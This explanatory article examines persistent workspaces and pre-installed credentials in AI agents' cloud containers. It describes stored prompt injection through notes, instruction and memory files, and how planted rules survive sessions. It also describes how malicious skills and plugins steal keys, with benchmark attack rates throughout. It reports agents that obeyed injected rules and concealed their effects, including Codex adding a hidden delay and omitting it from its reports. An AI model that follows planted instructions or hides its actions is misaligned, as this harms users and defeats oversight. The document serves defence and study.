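# Persistent workspaces and pre-installed credentials in AI agents' cloud containers: risks and safeguards

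## What does an agent's cloud container keep, and which keys does it hold?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands and editing files. Coding agents in particular often work in a container, an isolated environment on a cloud provider's machines that keeps the agent's commands separate from the user's computer. Some vendors use small virtual machines for the same purpose. Some containers are deleted when the task ends, while others keep their files so that the agent can resume work the next day. An agent that does anything outside its container needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves to a service that a request is permitted.

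Persistent workspaces and pre-installed credentials are both convenient, but each makes the other more dangerous. If a container keeps its files, an attacker's instruction, a copied password or a mistake can remain there and affect work days later. The damage depends largely on which keys the container holds.

Suppose a software team keeps one coding agent in one container. Every morning the agent resumes the container and finds the team's code as it left it, the packages it installed last week, and a notes file where it records useful facts, such as which test fails at random. The container also holds a token for the team's code repository and a key for its cloud account. In the simplest version, both are environment variables, which are named values that every program inherits from the program that started it. This setup is ordinary. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Persist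 session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* suggests almost the same use, stopping a coding agent overnight and resuming it in the morning with the project directory intact.

### The model, the harness and the container

The model keeps no state between calls, so each request must include all the information it needs. *Quine* (Ke, 2026), which builds agents from ordinary operating-system processes, treats the model as a remote service without persistent state. Software called the harness assembles each request by building the model's context (the text the model receives before its next step). It also runs the tools the model calls and stores the results.

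A session is one run of the agent, with its own conversation history. A new session starts with an empty history, but many harnesses also load instruction files such as AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md at the start. If the team's notes file is one of these, the model reads Monday's notes when it starts a new session on Tuesday.

Vendors use the word "session" differently, which causes confusion. Vercel, a hosting company, rents out containers for agents and calls them sandboxes. Its sessions are single runs of a virtual machine inside a longer-lived sandbox. An AWS session can stop, lose its machine and resume days later on a new one under the same identifier. Neither kind of session is quite the same as a conversation.

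Where the harness runs and where it stores its records also affect whether an agent can edit its saved conversation history. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on. AWS's example coding agent saves its conversation history in a folder inside the persistent workspace, where the agent's own shell commands can presumably reach it. Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, separates the harness from the container. The security firm Pluto Security (2026), which ran commands inside the container in sessions it started in April 2026, described a harness and an event log that are both outside it, where a compromised container cannot reach them.

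### What survives, and what brings it back

The workspace is everything in the container that the agent can read and change, including files, installed software and settings. How long each part lasts depends on where it is stored. An image is the fixed template, containing an operating system and some software, from which a platform starts a container. A volume is storage outside the container's own disk that the platform attaches as a folder. A snapshot is a saved copy of the disk, and sometimes of the memory, from which the container can start again.

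Restarting a container clears the memory of its running programs but keeps its disk. Replacing it deletes the disk and starts a new container from the image. Volumes survive both a restart and a replacement. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) checked these effects on a minimal deployment before trying them on real agent systems. The table also covers a new conversation in a container that is still running and a restore from a snapshot.

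| | New conversation | Process restart | Container replacement | Restore from snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | New session starts empty; old history stays where the harness saved it | Survives on disk or outside the container; lost if only in memory | Survives only on a volume or outside the container | Returns if it was on the saved disk or in saved memory |
| Process memory | Stays in programs still running | Lost | Lost | Returns only if the snapshot includes memory |
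| Environment variables | Stay in running programs | Configured values return; values set by hand in a shell do not | Configured values return | Return with saved memory; otherwise only configured values return |
| Files | Stay | Stay | Lost, except on volumes | Return as of the snapshot |
| Installed packages | Stay | Stay | Only those in the image or on a volume | Return as of the snapshot |
| Background jobs | Keep running | Stop, unless something starts them again | Stop, unless something starts them again | Resume if the snapshot includes memory; otherwise stop |
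| State in outside services | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays as it is now, with no return to the earlier state |

The bottom row is easy to overlook. If the agent opened a pull request, deleted a database record or started a cloud server, nothing that happens to the container undoes it.

The rows also overlap. A variable set in a shell disappears with that shell, but a line in a startup file sets it again in each new shell, so the variable lasts as long as the file does. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends using the startup file `~/.bashrc` for variables that a setup script should pass on to the agent.

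Products differ considerably in what they keep by default between sessions. E2B, another company that rents out sandboxes, saves both disk and memory when a user pauses a sandbox, so running programs resume too. It also offers a disk-only snapshot, but a sandbox restored from one reboots and loses its running programs. E2B keeps a paused sandbox indefinitely, until the user deletes it. Vercel also saves the disk by default whenever a session stops, and according to Vercel's *Snapshots*, the next session resumes from the most recent copy.

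By contrast, AWS's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, by default keeps memory and disk contents only as long as the machine lasts. An operator who turns on session storage, a preview feature in the spring of 2026, gets a single persistent folder. The platform copies what the agent writes there to durable storage during the session, saves anything remaining at shutdown and restores the folder on a new machine. This also restores packages inside the folder, but tools the agent installed elsewhere should be gone. AWS deletes the stored data after 14 days without use, or when the operator updates the agent's version.

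Cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start with some saved state. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each new session gets a fresh virtual machine and a fresh copy of the repository, but the machine's disk starts from a snapshot that the platform took after the user's setup script first ran. Packages that the script installed therefore carry over to later sessions, while packages that the agent installs during a session do not. The platform rebuilds the snapshot after roughly seven days, or sooner if the user changes the script or the list of allowed network hosts. OpenAI caches the state of a Codex container for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares that cache among everyone with access to the environment, so state can pass from one person to another.

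Suppose a program that the team's agent launched on Monday is still running when the container stops. With E2B's default, the program is running again when the container resumes on Tuesday. Vercel keeps the program's files but does not keep it running. AWS keeps only what the program wrote to the persistent folder.

### Why operators want persistence

The simplest reason to keep an agent's workspace between sessions is that starting over wastes work. When AWS introduced session storage in March 2026, its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026), explained that agents write code, install packages and generate files, all of which had been lost when a session stopped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues make a broader case in their survey of the field, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). They define a workspace as a persistent digital environment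 of files, terminals, browsers, repositories and applications, and argue that this environment, together with reusable procedures, turns isolated tool calls into work that an agent can complete. The survey is not a neutral source, because it argues for persistent workspaces, but it does describe what builders want.

Mastouri and colleagues counted how many deployed agent systems are designed to keep information between requests, and how many do. They searched GitHub for projects built with LangGraph, a widely used open-source agent framework, and kept Python repositories with at least 10 stars that ship a container deployment. They then read the code to confirm that each deployment runs a single agent defined in that repository, which left 433 systems. They classified a system as needing durable state if its design carries something from one request to later ones, such as a conversation,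 a run that waits for a person's approval, or stored memories.

By that test, 265 of the 433 systems (about 61%) need durable state. Of these, 99 lose it when the process restarts, 11 keep it through a restart but lose it when the platform replaces the container, and 155 keep it through both. Of the 99, 77 lose it because they include no persistent store, and the other 22 include one but never save the agent's state to it.

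These counts come from reading repositories, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems, chosen to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. To test memory, they replayed the three shortest single-session conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat assistants' long-term memory. They then restarted or replaced the container and asked a question that depended on earlier turns, logging the requests to the model to see whether those turns still reached it. Across all the failures they studied, including lost memory, 14 of 16 predicted failures occurred, as did all seven predicted successes that they could score. As the table would suggest, two systems kept their conversations when the container was restarted but lost them when it was replaced, because the data was on the container's own disk.

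The two wrong predictions both concerned one system whose downloaded image contained safeguards that its repository did not show, including a database on a volume. Mastouri and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because they counted a failure only on positive evidence. That seems a little generous, because hidden safeguards like these would make the true rate of loss lower than the count. With only 12 systems run, there is no good way to tell how common such safeguards are.

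For coding agents, the study's more important limit is that it defines "state" as conversations, paused runs and memories, and did not count how many agents keep a workspace full of files. It also covers only one framework, in public repositories. It does support a narrower point, that most of these systems are meant to keep state and that a developer has to arrange for it. In project histories, developers who noticed lost state most often fixed it by replacing in-memory storage with persistent storage, a repair found in 12 repositories.

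The study was about reliability, but two of its smaller findings matter for safety. In 6% of the 433 systems, every request goes into the same conversation thread, so all users share one history, and the agent may read what one user put there while it works for another. Of 22 systems that create sandboxes or other billable resources, 14 either have no code to release them or release them only through shutdown code that doesn't run when the container is killed suddenly, so the resources keep running after the container stops.

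### How the keys get in

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. The repository token in the example might allow reading one repository or writing to all of them. Many credentials are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it. It therefore matters a lot whether the container holds the token's real value.

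Operators supply a container with access in four main ways.

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put a raw key in an environment variable or a file, where any command the agent runs can read it. As of July 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's cloud sessions advises against putting credentials in environment variables, but also states that the product has no dedicated secrets store. If a user sets a GitHub token as an environment variable anyway, it passes into the container unchanged.

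A key can also be present only during setup. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex gives "secrets" to the setup scripts so that they can, for example, download private packages. It removes these secrets before the agent starts work, but ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task.

On cloud platforms, the operator often assigns the machine a role instead of storing a key on it. Software on the machine can then request temporary credentials with that role's permissions from a local address called the metadata service. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can do this, so deleting every key from the files would not remove that access.

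In the last method, the container holds a placeholder, and a service outside the container, called a credential proxy, adds the real key to outgoing requests. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* describes such a setup, in which the proxy writes the real key into the request's `Authorization: Bearer` header. Anthropic's Managed Agents also uses this method and, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, sends the real key only to domains the user has allowed.

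One container can combine several of these arrangements. In a Claude Code cloud session, the GitHub token may be the placeholder text `proxy-injected` while a database password in the same session is real. The team's agent could likewise have its repository token behind a proxy and get its cloud access from the metadata service. Whether the agent holds a key therefore has to be checked separately for each key.

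A container may also hold keys that nobody on the team put there. Pluto Security found a signed token for the platform's own network proxy inside a Managed Agents container, stored in environment variables that any process could read. The token was less useful to a thief than a true bearer token, because the proxy refused it when the researchers tried it from a different container. OpenAI similarly gives a key to the program that connects a customer's own environment to its agent service. Agent-written code can read that key, but OpenAI limits it to connecting environments.

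A credential can persist with the workspace once it is saved as a file. Docker keeps the credentials in its secret store off the sandbox's disk, but if someone signs in interactively from inside an agent, the sign-in can write credentials to that disk. Snapshots and templates can then include them. In the example, one such login would be enough to add a third key that the team never meant to store, and it would be restored every morning with the other files.

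### How untrusted text gets in

Most of what an agent reads was written by someone other than its user. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. An attacker can type this text into the conversation (direct prompt injection) or put it somewhere the agent will read it while working, such as a web page, a bug report or a package's documentation (indirect prompt injection).

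Only the team talks to the agent in the example, so the indirect route is the main worry. A stranger could file a bug report on the team's public repository containing an instruction to coding agents, and the agent would read it when asked to fix the bug. If the agent obeys the instruction at once, the attacker can do whatever the two keys allow during that session. If it copies the instruction into its notes file, the harness loads it into a new conversation the next morning, with nothing to show that it came from a bug report.

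## How does an injected instruction outlast the session that let it in?

Suppose the stranger files that bug report on Monday. The agent reads it, fixes the bug and finishes its session. Tuesday's session starts with an empty history, so the instruction in the report can do harm then only if something derived from it is still in the container and either reaches the model again or runs as a program.

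Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, use the term cross-session stored prompt injection (stored prompt injection, for short) for prompt injection that an agent saves in one session and that takes effect in a later one. They divide it into four stages: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. An attack can fail at any stage.

### From Monday's bug report to Tuesday's release

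Injection happens on Monday, when the bug report enters the model's context. Xie and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, like the stranger in the example, who can write things that the agent will read in normal operation but cannot directly edit the container's files, the harness or the model's context.

At the persistence stage, the agent saves something derived from the report in persistent state, which is anything that survives the end of a session and can affect a later one. For example, it might write in its notes file that an extra server should receive a copy of every release. A summary of the stranger's words also counts if it still pushes a later session towards the stranger's aim.

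Incorporation happens on Tuesday morning, when the harness loads the notes file and the model reads the line as part of the team's own records. Activation follows when someone asks for a release and the agent also uploads the team's code to the stranger's server. The stranger did not need to know that anyone would ask for a release on Tuesday, or to do anything after Monday.

Persistence and incorporation are easy to run together, and Xie and colleagues separate them with some notation. Let P be everything in persistent state, and let p be the part of it that the system accesses at a given step. The context that the model receives is then

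C = A(I, H, p, q)

where I stands for the system's or developer's instructions, H for the history of the current session, q for the current input, and A for the procedure that puts them together. P determines what can survive, and p determines what the model is later shown. A line in a file that no later session opens is in P but never in p. It stays harmless until some task leads the agent to open the file, perhaps weeks later. A clean record of what the model received on Tuesday is therefore no proof that the workspace is clean.

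The attack's name comes from stored cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the site saves the comment, and the browser of every later visitor runs the script. In reflected cross-site scripting, the script arrives with a single request and affects only that visit. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) liken ordinary indirect prompt injection to the reflected form, and an instruction that reaches an agent's memory files to the stored form.

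As with stored cross-site scripting, an injected instruction can cause harm long after the attacker has gone, and one exposure can affect many later sessions. Its success is harder to predict, because a model may read a stored instruction and ignore it, whereas a vulnerable page runs the injected script on every visit. Web developers can also encode a comment so that browsers display it as plain text, but there is no equally dependable way to mark text as data for a language model.

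### Stored text and stored code

In the example so far, the attack works only if the model reads the stored line and follows it. A session can also leave behind code, which the container runs whether or not the model reads it.

| What stays in the workspace | What brings it back | Does the model have to read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | The harness loads them when a session starts | Yes |
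| Notes and documents that an instruction file mentions | The agent opens them if they seem relevant | Yes |
| Entries in a searchable memory | A search returns them | Yes |
| Skills (saved instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task) | The agent selects the skill for a matching task | Yes, though the scripts then run as code |
| Shell startup files | Someone or something opens a new shell | No |
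| Hooks (commands that the harness runs at set events) | The event occurs, such as the user submitting a request | No |
| Scheduled jobs | The set time arrives while the container and its scheduler are running | No |
| Altered packages | A program uses the package | No |

If a model never followed injected instructions, poisoned notes would be harmless, but a poisoned startup file would still be dangerous. In the simplest version of the example, where both of the team's keys are environment variables, code in such a file could usually read them too.

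A single compromise can use both text and code. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious package altered both Claude Code's global MEMORY.md files and a hook that runs when the user submits a prompt. The changes persisted across projects, sessions and reboots. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50.

A poisoned instruction file can also enter a workspace without the agent making a mistake. Developers publish their CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files for others to copy, and Gadgil and colleagues point out that anyone who pastes one into a workspace adopts every instruction in it.

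Sometimes, though, the agent rewrites its own instructions. The security firm Lasso tested NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed environment for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with access to files and tools. According to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, the researchers gave the agent a malicious text file during a routine task, and the agent edited SOUL.md, the file that defines its character and rules. OpenClaw reads that file at the start of every session. NVIDIA replied that the sandbox had behaved as configured, which seems narrowly correct because the agent was allowed to edit its own files. This was one demonstration by a security vendor, and it doesn't show how often the attack would fail.

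### An instruction file left by a software library

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack in which code leaves text behind. The company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, built a small program that depended on a library it had made malicious. The team then asked OpenAI's Codex, with its internet access switched off, to change the program's greeting.

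When the library ran during the build, it checked for an environment variable that marks a Codex container, found it, and wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project. Without that variable it would have written nothing, so a developer who tried the library on an ordinary machine would have noticed no change. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its reports. Codex followed both instructions. It also used a code comment to ask any model that summarised the change not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary omitted it.

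The red team reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked how the attack went beyond an ordinary compromised dependency. On August 19 it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker's code is running in the build environment before any AGENTS.md appears.

OpenAI's point also holds for persistence. NVIDIA's test covered a single task, but in a workspace that keeps its files, the planted AGENTS.md would stay after the team removed the library. The same library could just as well have added a line to a startup file. The instructions in AGENTS.md mostly help disguise the attack, because the agent makes the harmful change itself in a normal pull request, and someone cleaning up after a bad package may not think to reread the project's instructions.

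### Multiplying the stages

Xie and colleagues measured each stage on XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 test cases that simulate online shopping, travel and finance work. The agent resembles OpenClaw and has a memory, a workspace and 14 tools. Each case starts in a fresh sandbox, where the agent receives the adversarial request and may save something. The researchers then end the session, discard its conversation history, keep only the state of the sandbox, and start a new session with an innocent request. They ran every case three times on each of five models, and on average the attack succeeded from start to finish in 41.9% of attempts.

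That figure, like the other benchmark rates below, describes attacks that researchers designed in a simulated workplace. These rates don't measure how often a real bug report would take over a real agent. They are more useful for comparing stages, files and models.

The success rate is a product of three others:

success rate = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent saves the injected content. The incorporation rate is the share of those saved items that reach the model in the later session, and the activation rate is the share of incorporated items that achieve the attacker's aim. With N attempts, N_W writes, N_I incorporations and N_A activations, the intermediate counts cancel:

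(N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I) = N_A / N

For GLM-5.1 in the shopping scenario, this gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.00, or about 0.345. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance, it gives 0.988 × 0.987 × 0.754, or about 0.735. (Both differ from the published totals by about a tenth of a percentage point, because of rounding and averaging over three runs.)

Models with similar total scores can behave very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 28.4% in the shopping scenario, not far below GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 usually declined to save the injected content but acted on it every time it came back. Llama saved it in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases where it returned. An operator would want to stop GLM-5.1's few bad writes. Llama's low activation rate may reflect limited ability more than caution, so a more capable replacement could be worse.

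Since the rates multiply, halving one of them halves the total, as long as the other two stay the same.

### Whether the agent saves the instruction

A model can refuse most plainly at the writing stage, and explicit refusals account for 71.3% of the failed writes in XSPI-Bench. In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues also found that simple attempts to use untrusted outside content to make agents overwrite their own memory files failed. They suspect that the agents treat these files as more privileged than others.

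*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Their system uses a language model to generate attacks, along with the files and web pages needed to run them. They used its output to build a benchmark of 330 cases that tests planting and acting separately. In a planting case, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains a malicious rule, and the test checks whether the rule ends up in a particular file. In an acting case, the rule is already there when the task begins.

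The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The OpenClaw columns average the published results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Codex ran GPT-5.4, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| File | OpenClaw: planted | OpenClaw: acted on | Codex: planted | Codex: acted on | Claude Code: planted | Claude Code: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
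| AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code) | 65.6 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| MEMORY.md | 62.2 | 64.4 | – | – | – | – |
| USER.md (facts about the user) | 65.6 | 56.7 | – | – | – | – |
| SOUL.md | 71.1 | 56.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Skills | 37.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison in OpenClaw, and Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat it as less sensitive. AGENTS.md had the most influence once poisoned. Skills were usually the hardest to plant, probably because the agent has to find a malicious package, perhaps download it, and install it in the right folder.

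The formula from XSPI-Bench does not apply to the two Codex figures for AGENTS.md, because the planting and acting cases contain different rules and tasks. The product of the two figures, about 49%, is therefore not a valid estimate of the risk of a complete attack. Each percentage for Codex or Claude Code is also based on only 30 cases.

The selection of cases matters even more, because Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack worked in a trial run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. After 1,500 generated samples, about 20% of planting cases and 46% of acting cases had passed. The table therefore shows how well attacks that worked on one model carry over to others. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Gadgil and colleagues, who also used different models. Most planting attempts fail, but Li and colleagues report a cost of under $0.10 per success, so an attacker can generate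 many attempts and use the ones that work.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, which appears to be the newest model in these studies, in Claude Code. The agent had to rank products, and a seller's web page included a request to remember to put the seller's product first in future. When the request was text, the agent stored the rule in 60.0% of cases. In a new session, with the page gone, it made the choice the seller wanted in 42.5%. Presenting the request as an image lowered these rates only slightly, to 52.5% and 40.0%. With an image without the request, the agent made the same choice in 2.5% of cases.

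So stored prompt injection still works on at least one recent model. But Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and the task was shopping, which put no code or keys at risk. None of these studies tests a large model released since September 2026.

### Whether the instruction comes back

Whether a saved instruction returns in a later session depends heavily on where the agent saved it. In XSPI-Bench, content that the system loads by default returned in 100% of cases, while content that the agent had to retrieve returned about half the time. The 100% is close to true by definition, since the harness loads those files regardless of what they contain. The rate for retrieved content is lower mostly because agents never searched, which accounts for 79.4% of failed incorporations. For the team's agent, the same poisoned line is therefore roughly twice as likely to return from a notes file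 that loads every morning as from a memory that the agent must search.

Attackers can try to make a planted instruction more likely to survive. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) attacked two kinds of memory that tend to lose such instructions. One is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Their attack gets the agent to revisit the attacker's page before acting, so a fresh copy of the instruction keeps entering the window. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled, but this one remained through about 20 later rounds of unrelated tasks.

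The other kind of memory stores entries in a database and retrieves those closest in meaning to the current request, so an instruction saved during a shopping task might never be retrieved during a flight booking. Yang and colleagues therefore surrounded the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that it would match many requests. Their method left about 240 copies in memory, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, and when the system retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. However, the agent had a database of 3,000 entries and went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's content, which is far more exposure than an attacker would get from one bug report.

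The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. It succeeded about 77% of the time when memory kept the raw history, about 12% when the agent instead wrote reflections on its experience, and between 3% and 15% when it distilled the experience into refined lessons. Yang and colleagues reject this rewriting as a defence because it can also turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. Their warning is fair, but the drop is still large for a step that nobody designed for security. The two models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, are well behind current ones.

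Stored rules lose little of their effect as unrelated sessions pass. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code, running GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after zero, two and four such sessions. In cases where the agent had initially stored the rule, the rate at which it followed the attacker fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini. If the example team runs one session each morning, most of the rules that worked on Monday would still work on Friday.

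### Whether the model acts on it

A model that reads a stored instruction may not act on it. In XSPI-Bench, this depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks that tried to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. A false fact needs the least cooperation from the model, which has no particular reason to reject what is in its own notes. If the team's notes gave the wrong address for the release server, the agent could send the code to a stranger while trying to do what the team asked.

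*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark built around attacks that look harmless at each step. In one example, a project note requires every release report to include a diagnostic section. A configuration file later defines that section as text copied from a private file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent may put the private text into a shared document.

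ClawTrojan contains 339 attack samples with a total of 919 malicious steps. GPT-5.4 without added defences failed on 95.5% of those steps, and on every step in 89.1% of the samples. The same model had a failure rate of zero on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two older benchmarks that confine each attack to a single session.

The contrast is large, but persistence is not the only difference. Tan and colleagues ran each new attack sample on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it did not produce the expected result, so the high rate on that model partly reflects how the samples were made. The attacks also succeeded on 90.1% of steps with GLM-5.1 and 88.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that they transfer to other models, although GLM-5.1 was also used in the validation. Each step starts from its own prepared workspace, so the 89.1% is the share of samples in which every step succeeded when tested separately.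 It does not show that one injection would run through the whole chain unaided.

Li and colleagues' benchmark offers a fairer test of what persistence adds because it includes 30 single-session attacks from the same generator. These succeeded 23.3% of the time on Codex and 16.7% on Claude Code. New single-session attacks can still work, so the age of the attacks in older benchmarks probably explains some of the gap between those benchmarks and ClawTrojan. On Codex, persistent attacks succeeded far more often, at 65.0% for both planting and acting. On Claude Code they succeeded only slightly more often, at 26.7% for planting and 21.7% for acting, and with so few cases that difference could be chance.

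Persistent memory can also let an attack spread its steps across sessions when no single session provides all the access it needs. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, studied an agent that never had file access and network access in the same session. It collected data in one session, saved the data and its own progress in memory, and sent the data out when a later session had a network connection. The complete sequence succeeded in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs, depending on the model. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the models to carry out each step, as an attacker might before publishing a model for others to download. An attacker who could only inject instructions, for example through a bug report, would find this much harder.

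The team might not notice a successful attack. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. In 55.7% of the cases in which the agent had already stored a rule from outside content, it followed the attacker's rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble such as looping or contradicting itself. One example is a complete, tidy expense summary that names the wrong company as the recipient of the money. The experiment made storage easier than usual, because the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and a failed attempt could get one follow-up. That affects how often the agent stores a rule more than how visible the consequences are. In the running example, Tuesday's release would go out on time, and the second copy would appear only in the container's network records, if anyone keeps them.

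## How do secrets leave the container, and where do copies stay?

The stranger got a copy of one of the team's releases by adding a line to the notes file. If the stranger had asked for the cloud key instead, they could have used it from another computer long after the agent's session ended. Keys can also leak by other routes, because a week of ordinary work can leave copies in places that nobody thinks of as secret.

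### Any program the agent starts can read the key

A key stored in an environment variable also reaches programs that don't need it, because programs inherit the variables of the program that started them. In the simplest version of the example, the harness starts a shell with the cloud key in its environment, the shell starts a package installer, and the installer runs the packages' setup scripts. All of them have the key, although only the deployment command needs it. On Linux, a process can usually also read the variables that another process under the same user account started with.

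Moving the key into a file adds little protection, because file permissions separate user accounts and an agent's commands usually all run under one account. Any script in a package the agent installs can therefore read the file, even if only that account has access.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeClawArena, a benchmark that runs 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences. In 20 of the tasks, the user installs a skill that includes a script with an ordinary purpose, such as generating images, and asks the agent to run it. The script first sends the attacker the value of every environment variable whose name contains a word like KEY, TOKEN or PASSWORD, then does its advertised job.

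On NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the malicious code in 16 of the 20 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 8. Opus was the safer model in most of the benchmark. Niu and colleagues think it did worse here because it follows instructions better, and the user had asked for the script.

Another 20 tasks used a plugin that loads into the harness. On OpenClaw and NemoClaw, this attack succeeded every time with every model, because the plugin copies the secrets before the model receives any text. SeClaw stopped it every time by not loading such plugins. Telling the model to keep keys secret can therefore prevent only leaks that involve the model.

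Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists a vulnerability in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) that let a malicious repository send out API keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted the repository. The vulnerability affected versions before 2.0.65, and Aviatrix lists no public exploit.

### One key, many copies

Suppose a deployment test fails because the cloud provider refuses a request. The agent sensibly prints its environment variables to check which account it is using, but the output includes the cloud key. The harness passes that output to the model, and from there the key can spread without any attacker.

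| Where a copy collects | How the key gets there | What can expose it later |
|---|---|---|
| Command output | A command prints its environment or a configuration file | The harness adds the output to the model's context |
| The model's context | The harness includes the output in its requests | Later requests in the session carry the key to the model's provider again |
| Session transcript | The harness saves the conversation | Any program that can read the transcript folder |
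| Summary of a long session | The model shortens earlier turns but keeps the settings | The summary stays in context after the original text has gone |
| Notes and memories | The agent records what it found while debugging | The harness loads the notes in a new session |
| Shell history | A person or agent types the key as part of a command | A search through old commands |
| Logs | The harness or another program records each command in full | A request to read the logs |
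| Commits | The agent adds a configuration file to the repository | Clones include the old version even after a later commit deletes the file |
| Caches | A build tool saves its settings or results | Later builds, including other people's if they share the cache |
| Snapshots | The platform saves the disk, and sometimes the memory | Every container that starts from the snapshot |
| Image layers | A step in building the image writes the key to disk | Anyone who can download the image |

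A container image consists of layers, each of which records the changes from one build step. If one step writes a key to a file and the next step deletes the file, the file doesn't appear in the finished container, but the earlier layer still contains the key.

A model's caution does not prevent these copies. In *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, a blogger called nxb1t gave AWS keys to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running GPT-5.2. The model refused to work with the keys and advised replacing them, but OpenCode had already saved them in a database and in separate history files. Codex also suggested replacing an API key at the end of a conversation, and that key was still in its session folder. This was one person's check of two products, but a harness saves what the user typed however the model responds.

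Notes files need more care than transcripts because the harness loads them back into the model's context. In one SafeClawArena task, a malicious skill told the agent to copy every value from the project's `.env` file (a common place for configuration secrets) into MEMORY.md, supposedly to save time later. After a restart, the user asked the agent to verify the settings, and it displayed the credentials. In another 20 tasks, which need no malicious skill, the user asks the agent to debug a connection and save the key findings, and the agent may include the password among them.

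Secrets in logs are easy to miss because the screen can hide them. Niu and colleagues found that all three platforms mask recognisable credentials in what the user sees, but write them unmasked to the log file. If the team's agent ran a command containing the cloud key, a developer watching the session might see asterisks in its place. If someone asked the agent a week later to check the log for errors, the full key could re-enter the model's context and be copied into a new transcript.

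The agent can also copy a key into the repository, where everyone with access to the code can see it. In its demonstration of poisoned memory files, Cisco asked the poisoned Claude Code where to store an API key. The agent recommended a source file that would go into the repository, advised against environment variables and offered to create the files. Stored prompt injection can therefore lead to a leak even if the stored text contains only bad security advice.

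### Deleting a key and revoking it

If the team notices Monday's output on Wednesday and deletes the environment variable, the copies in the transcript, the log and Tuesday's snapshot still work, because the cloud provider checks a key against its own records and cannot tell where the caller found it.

To make every copy useless at once, including copies it never finds, the team has to revoke the key, which means telling the provider to stop accepting it. Creating a new key is not enough, because many services let the old one keep working so that programs can switch over. It makes sense to revoke the key before cleaning up, because someone could use it while the team searches transcripts and old commits.

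Persistence makes a half-finished repair more likely to fail. If the team deletes the key without revoking it and later restores the container from an older snapshot, a working key comes back with the files. If the team has revoked it, the restored copy is only clutter. (An expiry date has the same effect even when nobody notices the leak, provided it arrives before the thief does.)

Revoking the key does not undo what someone has already done with it. A thief may have downloaded data, started servers or used the cloud key to create another credential, which would keep working after the revocation. The team would also have to check the provider's records for actions that nobody on the team took.

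### How often agents leak planted secrets

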